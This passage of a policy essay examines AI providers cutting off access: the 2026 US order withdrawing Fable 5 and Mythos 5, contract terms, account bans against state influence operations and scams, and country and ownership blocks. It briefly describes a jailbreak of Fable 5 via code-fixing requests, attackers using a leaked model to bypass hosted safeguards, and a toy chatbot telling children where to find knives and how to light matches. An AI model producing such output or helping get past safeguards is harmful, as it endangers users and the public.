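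Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of his dilemma, but it later developed a good safety record. The same article credits this to redundant protections and the small number of competent operators. Hosted AI also has few operators. However, the article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and that description fits general-purpose AI well.

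Partial measures and fallbacks can fail for reasons specific to AI. In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to get past the safeguards on a hosted one. The company decides against keeping its approved customers online, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. An older model from the same developer may share the fault that led to the withdrawal. In the antiviral scenario, the company refuses to bring back its earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

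This is why *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends fallbacks that do not use AI. It argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services running when an AI system stops, with rules for each sector because the harm from an interruption varies. It also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. Existing law requires less. The EU's AI Act says only that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, such as backup plans.

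Such a duty would have to counteract an incentive that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They note that the incentive to get round a limit on AI grows with the value the limit sacrifices. A fallback sacrifices some value every day. A hospital that relies on its staff to take over from a model has to keep paying for their training and practice, even if the model runs for years without stopping.

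## The view that cutoffs are a power over customers that needs limits

A customer with a good fallback can still object to how a provider, or a government acting through the provider, cuts it off. People who make this objection have the opposite worry from the sceptics, as they expect those in control to end access too readily because most of the harm falls on others.

People who hold this view point first to the contracts, which let Anthropic suspend an integrator's product over one user's violation, with no compensation and no appeal procedure if Anthropic is mistaken. The integrator may already have hired staff and signed up users for that product. The provider may also be a competitor, as Anthropic was to Windsurf.

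A foreign customer also depends on the provider's government, which it did not elect and whose orders override the customer's contract. For most American allies this was a theoretical worry until June 2026, when the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone to comply.

### Objections to the June order

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the grounds for it. According to Anthropic's statement, the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The technique consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could do the same work and that such a small finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions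 of people. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", which is considerably more than Anthropic promises its own customers.

Two days after the order, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, asked the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director to lift it. SC Media later counted 126 signers of their open letter, including 21 chief executives and at least 26 current or former heads of security. The signers included employees of Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Google.

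The letter argued that the cutoff hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that he thought the government was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can use one as a blueprint, but security teams need one to understand what to repair. Stamos said only the restricted Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. The signers wanted the government to base restrictions on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to use them only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety.

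Their argument has a weak point. They complained in the letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", but they also listed models with similar abilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said these statements contradicted each other. He added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. The letter's two claims are compatible if Fable 5 was better overall but no better at the task that worried the government. In that case, though, defenders with access to the alternatives lost only a modest advantage.

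The government's defenders thought Anthropic had invited the order. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the White House's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation. He also wrote that Fable 5 was simply Mythos with guardrails, so the wrong people would get Mythos's abilities if the guardrails failed.

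Outsiders could not judge this without the evidence. On 18 June four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for it in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether the department had given the company a chance to fix the fault, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what would restore access and who would decide. The members gave the department eight days to answer and offered a classified session if necessary.

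### What other countries concluded

The European Commission objected first to unequal treatment. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, used the dispute to press for laws that would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The EU says it gets more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property from companies outside the bloc, according to *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026). Members of the European Parliament largely agreed that this dependence was an urgent problem but disagreed about the remedy. Some called for deregulation, while others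 wanted stricter rules, public investment and a digital tax.

Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026). An earlier note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, gives a strong reason to doubt that this would be enough. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the Council called the June cutoff a "kill switch" made real and warned that hosting data and computing in France might help in negotiations with Washington but could not prevent another cutoff. Who controls the machines matters more than where they are, because an American company has to obey American orders wherever its servers are.

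In statements reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own models or negotiate access to foreign ones. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe had to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen described the obstacles to building: France's Mistral had "fallen far behind", and Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity. Röttger's plan is cheaper, but a contract with Anthropic alone would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. The plan would also need a commitment from the US government.

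India has sought protection against abrupt cutoffs. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in its technology ministry, raised the matter with American officials at a summit in Washington and told reporters that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports him as saying the Americans had indicated that access, once given, would not be withdrawn. The Tribune reports a more cautious version, in which he said access would not be an issue "for trusted partners". The difference is important because a partner that lost its trusted status would no longer be covered by the assurance.

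Despite the assurance, Krishnan wanted at least three or four trusted sources for important technologies, and his ministry was already checking critical code with other AI models. He put these models at 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capability, according to Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). Others in India called for a national fund of ₹500 billion a year and for wider use of open-source and Chinese models.

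### The prosecutor's email account

Europeans who worry about American control often cite an older case that did not involve AI models. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains that such sanctions forbid American companies to provide technological services to the person named, with penalties of up to twenty years in prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

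It is unclear who switched off Khan's account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court and had been in touch with it throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but that statement did not identify who disconnected him. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the UK House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court had made the decision (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

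The case therefore suggests that sanctions on one person can end that person's use of a service their employer pays for. It is poor evidence that an American company shut down an international court, as some retellings imply. The court kept working, and backed up evidence in case Microsoft stopped serving it. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source alternative, though it was still using Microsoft products months later.

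Milward told the committee that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts and could supply a version of its cloud that runs disconnected for a time. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that the company's lawyers also found a possible way around the problem. They concluded that Microsoft only supplies a platform, so each customer must decide whether a sanctioned employee keeps an account. That argument would not have helped in June 2026, when the government addressed its order to the provider.

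### Six demands

The people who want limits on cutoffs ask for different things, and few ask for all of them.

| Demand | Who has made it | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Krishnan; Nadia Kadhim of the research non-profit Aithos | Customers could save work and test a fallback before access ended |
| Reasons | Anthropic; the four members of Congress | The accused could fix the fault or dispute the facts |
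| Appeal | Kadhim | Someone other than the person who ordered the cutoff could reverse it |
| Continuity of service | Krishnan | Existing customers would keep the model, or an adequate substitute |
| Equal treatment | European Commission | Access would depend on risk or conduct, not on nationality |
| A model they can run themselves | Rieck; advocates of open-weight models | No outside company could end access |

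A provider can grant the first four in a contract, but only as far as the law allows it to keep serving the customer. Only a government can commit to giving notice before an export order or hearing an appeal against one.

The most serious objection to requiring notice is that it would also warn abusers. Someone collecting answers for distillation could work faster until the deadline, and an attacker could open a second account. Even when a provider withdraws a model from everyone, a week's notice would give anyone who knew of a dangerous jailbreak another week to use it. But this objection applies only when the customer, or someone else with access, might exploit the delay. Withholding notice does not improve safety when the provider is short of computing capacity, as Anthropic said it was when it cut Windsurf's supply.

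Providers can also answer that customers accepted the terms. A large company can negotiate or account for the risk, and US government customers obtained better terms from OpenAI. A small integrator usually has to accept the standard contract. Patients at a hospital that uses the integrator's product never agreed to those terms, though the hospital could have insisted on a fallback when it bought the software.

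The last reply is that rival models exist. This is fairly convincing when a company makes the decision itself, since a customer dropped by Anthropic can go to OpenAI. But both companies are subject to the American government, so a second American supplier offers less protection against a cutoff which that government wants. India's other models reduce its loss, but by Krishnan's own estimate they do not replace Mythos.

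### Making room for emergencies

The demands for reasons and an appeal are the easiest to reconcile with emergency cutoffs, because both can be met afterward. The provider or government would stop the model at once, explain why within days, and have someone who had not made the decision review it. If the details would help attackers, the reviewer could see them in confidence, much as the members of Congress proposed.

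Such an exception needs a deadline, or a provider could avoid the other rules indefinitely by declaring an emergency. What happens at the deadline depends on the danger. If a customer is accused of a minor breach, access could return automatically unless the reviewer objects. Automatic return would be reckless if the model might help someone kill thousands of people. In that case the cutoff should stay in force until the reviewer rules, and the reviewer should have to rule by the deadline.

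A notice requirement can work if it exempts cases in which a warning would defeat the purpose of the cutoff. Guaranteeing continued access is harder. A provider can promise to keep an older model available unless that model shares the dangerous fault. But Krishnan first described the American assurance as a promise never to withdraw access once given, which would rule out ever cutting off India.

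Equal treatment conflicts more with export controls than with emergency action. In an emergency, a provider can still treat customers equally by withdrawing a model from everyone, or by keeping an approved list that foreign hospitals can join on the same terms as American ones. The US government would answer that nationality matters when a model can serve as a weapon. But the rule it chose was also awkward for American companies, because many employ foreign engineers. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that such restrictions could "slow patching, fracture teams" and push people towards less visible workarounds.

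If a customer runs a model itself, nobody can stop that copy remotely. But a customer may not need its own copy of the most capable model. A hospital could use a hosted model for its daily work and keep a weaker open-weight one for the tasks it cannot interrupt. The provider could then still stop the hosted model, with less harm to patients. This depends on developers continuing to publish good open models, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on commercial companies to do so. If they stopped, the hospital could keep the copy it had, but that copy would fall further behind newer models every year.

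## Whether closing accounts stops state influence operations and other misuse

Providers close individual accounts far more often than they cut off a country or withdraw a model. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI acted against more than 40 networks of users who had broken its rules, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These included hackers, scammers and groups running influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, often on behalf of a state. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity alone in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

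Closing an account ends its use but is much less certain to end the campaign, because in the best-documented influence cases the operators needed the account for only a small part of their work.

### How investigators choose what to close

Investigators seldom find a single incriminating request, because hostile groups often ask for things that ordinary customers also want, such as a translation, a code fix or a website. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request alone.

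Suppose 100 accounts in a million belong to influence operations, and an automatic filter catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. The filter would flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than one in ten flagged accounts would belong to influence operations. If a provider automatically closed every flagged account, most of the closures would be mistakes.

Hosting gives providers an early view of some campaigns. A social media company can spot an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic says that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built", as quoted by WDBO. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes nine influence cases, with operators in Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic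 details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

### How OpenAI grades an operation's reach

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Ben Nimmo, who wrote it, is now a principal investigator at OpenAI. The scale has six categories, based mainly on how far a campaign's material spreads beyond the accounts its operators control.

| Category | What happened | An operation OpenAI placed there |
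|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts stayed on one platform and did not spread | Chinese campaigns about US data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | Posts appeared on several platforms, but few real people shared them | The public side of Focus Lens News |
| 3 | Material reached real audiences on several platforms | A content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network |
| 4 | Mainstream media carried it | An Iranian network of invented journalists |
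| 5 | A politician or other prominent person took it up | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| 6 | It led to a policy change or other concrete action, or called for violence | None so far |

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the operations OpenAI has tracked rose above Category 1 or 2. But the scale can rank a small operation above a larger one. OpenAI put Rybar's content farm in Category 3 because it saw no mainstream outlet repeat the material, although Rybar's main Telegram channel alone has about 1.4 million subscribers. It gave another Russian operation a low Category 4 because African news sites had published its articles, which were credited to "Dr Manuel Godsin", who almost certainly does not exist. That operation's largest Facebook page had only some 3,000 followers.

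The scale also does not measure persuasion. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains an open question whether foreign influence campaigns change public opinion at all. An operation in Category 5 has been noticed by someone important, but that person may not have changed anyone's mind.

### A Russian front in Latin America

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned a group of accounts originating in Russia. It called the operation "Dark Clark" and rated it Category 5, the highest grade it has given any of the 30 influence operations it has exposed.

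The operators ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented leader, "Mia Clark". The centre recruited researchers to interview experts and write reports (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

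The operators say that in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school held such an event. After a Polish outlet reported on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. That same month, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to Johnson.

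The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material. Without it, they would have spent more time on the reports, but they would still have had the think tank, its unwitting staff and its press contacts. If OpenAI closed the accounts shortly before it announced the bans, it also acted too late to prevent the incidents in Peru and Bolivia.

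Exposing the operation probably did more damage than closing its accounts. Once OpenAI had linked the Social Research Center to Russia, the center's employees could leave and editors could reject its work. OpenAI could make that link because the operators had typed details of their internal business, including wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing, into an American company's product. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators' attempt to save work with AI "helped get them caught".

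The operators took credit for some events they had not caused, and OpenAI warned that their account of their own impact "cannot be taken at face value" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). This is a general problem with evidence from chat logs, since employees writing to their superiors have an incentive to exaggerate.

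ChatGPT mattered more to the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen small and medium outlets ran almost 100 of the articles. Linvill thought an Iranian group would have struggled much more to write publishable English a few years earlier. Closing accounts hinders operators like these more, but only until they find another model that writes well. It also does not remove what they have already published. Posts by one of the fake authors were still on the community section of the US site Daily Kos when NPR reported the case.

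### A Chinese campaign that went ahead anyway

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) provides the clearest test of whether an operation needs a particular model. OpenAI banned one ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which included hostile comments, complaints from fake foreign residents, and claims that she had far-right leanings.

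At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, clearly on the same campaign. The report matched most of the original plan. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The operation also reached almost nobody. The most-watched of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views, and its most-viewed image on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. Those removals may have hurt the campaign more than losing ChatGPT did, although much of the material may simply have been unappealing.

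The user described a much larger programme against critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province and thousands of fake accounts. Staff there had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which no provider can revoke. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (about 0.3 percent) received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify all of these claims, but some matched accounts and posts that its investigators found online.

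The timing of the ban also matters. If OpenAI had closed the account when ChatGPT first refused, it would not have seen the later status report or learned that the campaign had gone ahead. Investigators can have good reasons to leave an account open for a while, but doing so risks helping the operation, and this user did get some editing done in the meantime.

Harassment of the programme's targets continued. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes another group that asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying ("Teacher Li"), whom the first user had also discussed attacking. ChatGPT refused again. The group probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients, and OpenAI did not identify the first user as a member. Banning one contractor does not remove a government's demand for the work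 when it can hire others.

### Operators who came back

OpenAI has documented a few cases of banned operations returning. In October 2025 it reported new activity by "Stop News", an operation, probably Russian, that it had banned before. The operators were using ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models.

A second operator moved to a different provider after OpenAI banned it. OpenAI disrupted an operation it called "A2Z" in 2024 and later concluded that the same actor was behind an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. The operation Anthropic exposed appears to be the "influence-as-a-service" business described in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Its operators used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts and to decide how they should engage with other users, and they reached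 tens of thousands of real accounts.

OpenAI said it could make the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. An operator who moves to a provider that publishes nothing, or to an open-weight model, may never be recognised. The known cases of operators returning are therefore a minimum. People outside the providers also can't calculate what share of banned operators return, because they don't know how many gave up.

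Some operators never relied on a single provider. The operator behind the Godsin articles also used Google's Gemini. Others hide their location or keep spare accounts, which makes it harder for a provider to tell a new customer from a returning one.

Even an operator who never returns may keep their most important asset, an audience. In the Rybar case, one ChatGPT user generated seven short posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Because both posts came from the same batch, audience size explains the difference far better than writing quality does, and closing the ChatGPT account did not remove the larger account's followers.

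OpenAI's bans also did not affect the articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community that Russian operators promoted with ChatGPT, because none of the articles came from OpenAI's models. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August 2026, says the website consisted mostly of other people's research. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copies. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliated.

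Closures work better when several companies act together. In the Godsin case, Meta tipped off OpenAI and banned the operation's Facebook pages, while OpenAI banned the account used to write for them. The operators lost an audience as well as a writing tool, though they could still send articles to newspapers.

### Hackers and scammers

Closures may do more against people who lack a state's resources. Anthropic concluded in its September report that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop. A criminal who depends on a model for that skill loses a great deal when the account closes, while a state team still has its own experts.

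In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave hackers abilities they could not have obtained elsewhere. That is reassuring about the models, but it also implies that banning those hackers took little away from them.

Losing access interrupts an automated scam more directly than it interrupted the Russian operators, who had to write their own progress reports. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, scammers probably based in Cambodia used the API to run a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating agency. The operation was likely defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. OpenAI banned the API customer along with a group of ChatGPT accounts. The chatbot would then have stopped answering until the scammers connected it to another model.

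### Cutting off a single product

A provider has much more influence over a developer who works openly and wants to keep selling a product. Three cutoffs by OpenAI on safety grounds illustrate this, with quite different outcomes.

In January 2024 a start-up called Delphi built a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A political action committee supporting Phillips paid for it. OpenAI, whose rules prohibited political campaigning and imitating people without their consent, suspended Delphi's account days before the New Hampshire primary. The committee had already asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source software, and the bot briefly stayed online without ChatGPT, but Delphi took it down after the suspension. Because the bot could run without OpenAI's model, OpenAI's influence came from Delphi's wish to remain a customer.

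In January 2025 an engineer posted videos of a motorised rifle that aimed and fired in response to spoken commands interpreted by an OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had spotted the violation itself and told the engineer to stop. Cutting off his access removed the voice control, but he still had the rifle and motors and could have connected them to other speech software. It is unclear whether he regained access.

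In November 2025 consumer researchers found that FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, would tell a child where to find knives and how to light matches, and would discuss sexual practices. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy took its toys off sale. It began selling them again after what it described as a week of safety review, and its software soon offered newer OpenAI models. The suspension seems to have led FoloToy to fix the toy, although a week is little time to test how a toy behaves over months of conversation with children.

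The Kumma bear is the best evidence that revoking access can make a product safer, because its maker could be found, depended on sales of the toy and could fix the fault. None of this applies to a covert operator in Russia. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had tested the bear, so a similar toy that nobody tested could have stayed on sale.

### Users cut off by mistake

Closures also affect people who have done nothing wrong. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. The problem began at 13:26 UTC, according to Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a third-party copy of the status updates. OpenAI publicly identified the wrongful suspensions about two hours later and said at 19:09 that it had restored access. It was still finding more affected users two hours after that,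 and it closed the incident the next morning, nearly 17 hours after the problem began.

The status page didn't give the cause or the number of users affected. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was among the affected services, so some people probably lost a working day. OpenAI made a related mistake later that month, when it wrongly cancelled the subscriptions of a small number of users and took about ten hours to fix the error (OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026)).

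Reports from 7 November are much weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected unverified complaints from users, some of whom paid $200 a month. Most said they had received no email before losing access, and a developer said that years of saved chats had become unreachable. Some closures may have been justified, since several involved shared accounts. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many were, which also makes it hard for a wrongly suspended user to prove a mistake.

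The June errors were easy to recognise because the fault affected many people at once, but a mistaken judgement about one customer in the gray zone would not appear on a status page.

### Why the threat reports cannot settle it

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said that the cases in its September report were among the most notable and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI devoted its whole June 2026 report to two Chinese campaigns that had reached almost nobody. One criticised the building of American data centres, and the other had ties to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT's security. Nimmo said that "this was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate", as Tom's Hardware reported. But OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in both subjects, and its choice of cases can't be treated as a representative sample of misuse.

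The companies also judge their own success. They commonly call an operation "disrupted" once they have banned its accounts, whether or not the campaign continued. OpenAI often refers to "a cluster" or "a set" of accounts without giving a number, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed most of an operation's access or a small part. It also admits that it can't always confirm what happened outside its service, and in one case it said it had too little evidence to assess the covert part of an operation.

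Closing accounts plausibly helps, but how much is unknown. It has few downsides when the provider has identified the right person, and the investigations behind closures have exposed operations that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But much of the value of that exposure could come from publishing the findings, even if the banned operators resumed work on another model the same week.

### What data would settle it

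A better test would follow each operation from before the closure until well after it. The provider would record when the operators first used its model, when staff noticed them, and when it closed their accounts and how many. Each week, social media companies would count the operation's posts that they could find on their platforms and the real people those posts reached.

A fall in posting after a provider closes an operation's accounts would not prove that the closure worked, because posting might have fallen anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banned operation drops from 1,000 posts a week to 600, while similar operations that no provider has yet banned drop from 1,000 to 900. The closure then accounts for roughly 300 of the 400 lost posts. The comparison would need cases in which social media companies had not removed accounts at the same time, since the effect of those removals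 would otherwise be attributed to the AI provider.

Providers would also need to track banned operators across each other's services. They could compare technical traces and report what share of those operators reappeared on any of their services within, say, six months. They still couldn't see operators who switched to open-weight models, but if a supposedly closed operation kept posting, that would show it had found some substitute. The same records should include the number of wrongful suspensions, how long each lasted and how many appeals succeeded.

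Posts and views are only an indirect measure of harm. For scams, investigators could count victims and the money they lost. For influence operations, they would have to find out whether the material changed people's beliefs or behaviour, for instance by surveying similar groups who had and had not seen it. That is difficult because most operations reach few people, and it may be impossible when a campaign's main effect is to frighten a handful of dissidents into silence.

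## Whether blocking countries and their companies holds

A provider has to work out who a covert operator is before it can close the operator's account. A country block skips that step by refusing every request that appears to come from a certain place, whoever sent it and for whatever purpose. The block is easy to enforce, but anyone who can make a request appear to come from somewhere else can get around it.

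### OpenAI's warning of June 2024

Around 24 June 2024, OpenAI emailed API customers whose requests seemed to come from countries it did not serve. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9* reproduces part of the message. OpenAI told these customers that they had "API traffic from a region that OpenAI does not currently support" and that it would begin new blocking measures on 9 July.

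The places affected included mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. Heise's *OpenAI warns Chinese* adds the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine and says paying from an unsupported place could also get an account blocked, even if the customer connected from elsewhere.

OpenAI had never officially served any of these places, so it was enforcing an old rule more strictly. It had blocked the ChatGPT website for Chinese network addresses from the start. But according to Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, developers in China could often call the API directly, though the calls sometimes failed. They had built products on this access, which OpenAI tolerated without ever promising to provide it.

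OpenAI gave no reason for the change. Its spokeswoman confirmed only that the company was taking "additional steps" against such traffic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, published after the block took effect, noted that no government had ordered it. Lu suggested possible motives, including Chinese hacking, fear that rivals were training on OpenAI's outputs, and the export controls on AI models that Washington was then preparing.

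### Traffic that customers could not trace

The warning also reached customers who did not want to serve the blocked places, including the developer whose Cloudflare app had sent some of its requests from China. The likely cause, according to the forum thread *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, is that Cloudflare runs a customer's code on a machine near the visitor, so a visitor in China could make the app call OpenAI from a machine in or near China. The developer restricted the app to supported countries, but OpenAI's support staff would not confirm that this had solved the problem, so the developer had to wait to see whether the account would still work after 9 July. Another Cloudflare user complained in *Unsupport API Traffic Issues (OpenAI has detected traffic from unsupported regions)* of "a lot of guesswork".

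Some of the warnings look like errors. unwire.hk (2024) quoted a customer who said he used the API only from a server in America and his home in Dnipro, Ukraine, and another who mentioned only Spain and Switzerland. OpenAI supported all four countries. Someone else may have been using these customers' keys, or OpenAI may have misread their locations. The customers could not tell, because OpenAI had not shown them which key or region triggered the warning.

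OpenAI acknowledges in its help page *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* that people in supported countries still sometimes get the unsupported-country error. In *API issue*, a paying customer, denny_woods, reported that the same error had stopped all of his services, which had run normally through a Cloudflare gateway for years.

Two weeks' notice is fairly generous given that the contracts guarantee no fixed period, but it was much less useful to customers who didn't know what to fix.

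### Rival offers and Microsoft's open door

Chinese providers began courting the blocked customers within a day or so. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, offered 150 million free tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), including 50 million for GLM-4, its rival to GPT-4. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Baidu offered 50 million tokens, plus more to match a customer's OpenAI credit, and that Alibaba offered 22 million. Chen reports in *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* that Zhipu also promised training courses.

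The free tokens addressed the cost of moving an application to a different model, which had kept many developers from leaving. It is harder to say whether the Chinese models were good enough. A Chinese technology outlet estimated that they could replace GPT in 80 percent of common uses, but Lu could not find out how it got that number. She put more weight on the fact that developers had paid middlemen and put up with unreliable connections to reach OpenAI's models, which suggests that they thought the local ones were clearly worse.

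Many of OpenAI's customers in China did not have to give up its models, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, also sold access to them through its Azure cloud. On 25 June, the day news of the block spread in China, Microsoft published a step-by-step guide on WeChat to moving from OpenAI's own API to Azure. When asked about Hong Kong, Microsoft replied that its service there had not changed and that "OpenAI makes its own decisions", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access*. The day before the block began, OODA Loop relayed a similar statement that eligible customers in mainland China could keep using models that ran outside the country.

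Microsoft closed this cloud channel to individual developers in mainland China on October 21, 2024, but kept it open to companies, according to Yicai's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* attributes the change to local regulatory requirements. Individuals there could therefore still use OpenAI's models openly for more than three months after OpenAI's block, and Chinese regulation apparently ended that access.

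### Anthropic's ownership rule

A block based on location misses a Chinese company that opens an office in Singapore. Anthropic tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule based on ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation, wherever it operates, that is controlled through its ownership from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such a country.

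Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel these companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever their offices are. It also feared that they would use Claude in products for foreign militaries, or to improve their own models through distillation. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes a lawyer, Nicholas Cook, who called the ban the first formal, public one of its kind by a major American AI company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue Anthropic stood to lose in the hundreds of millions.

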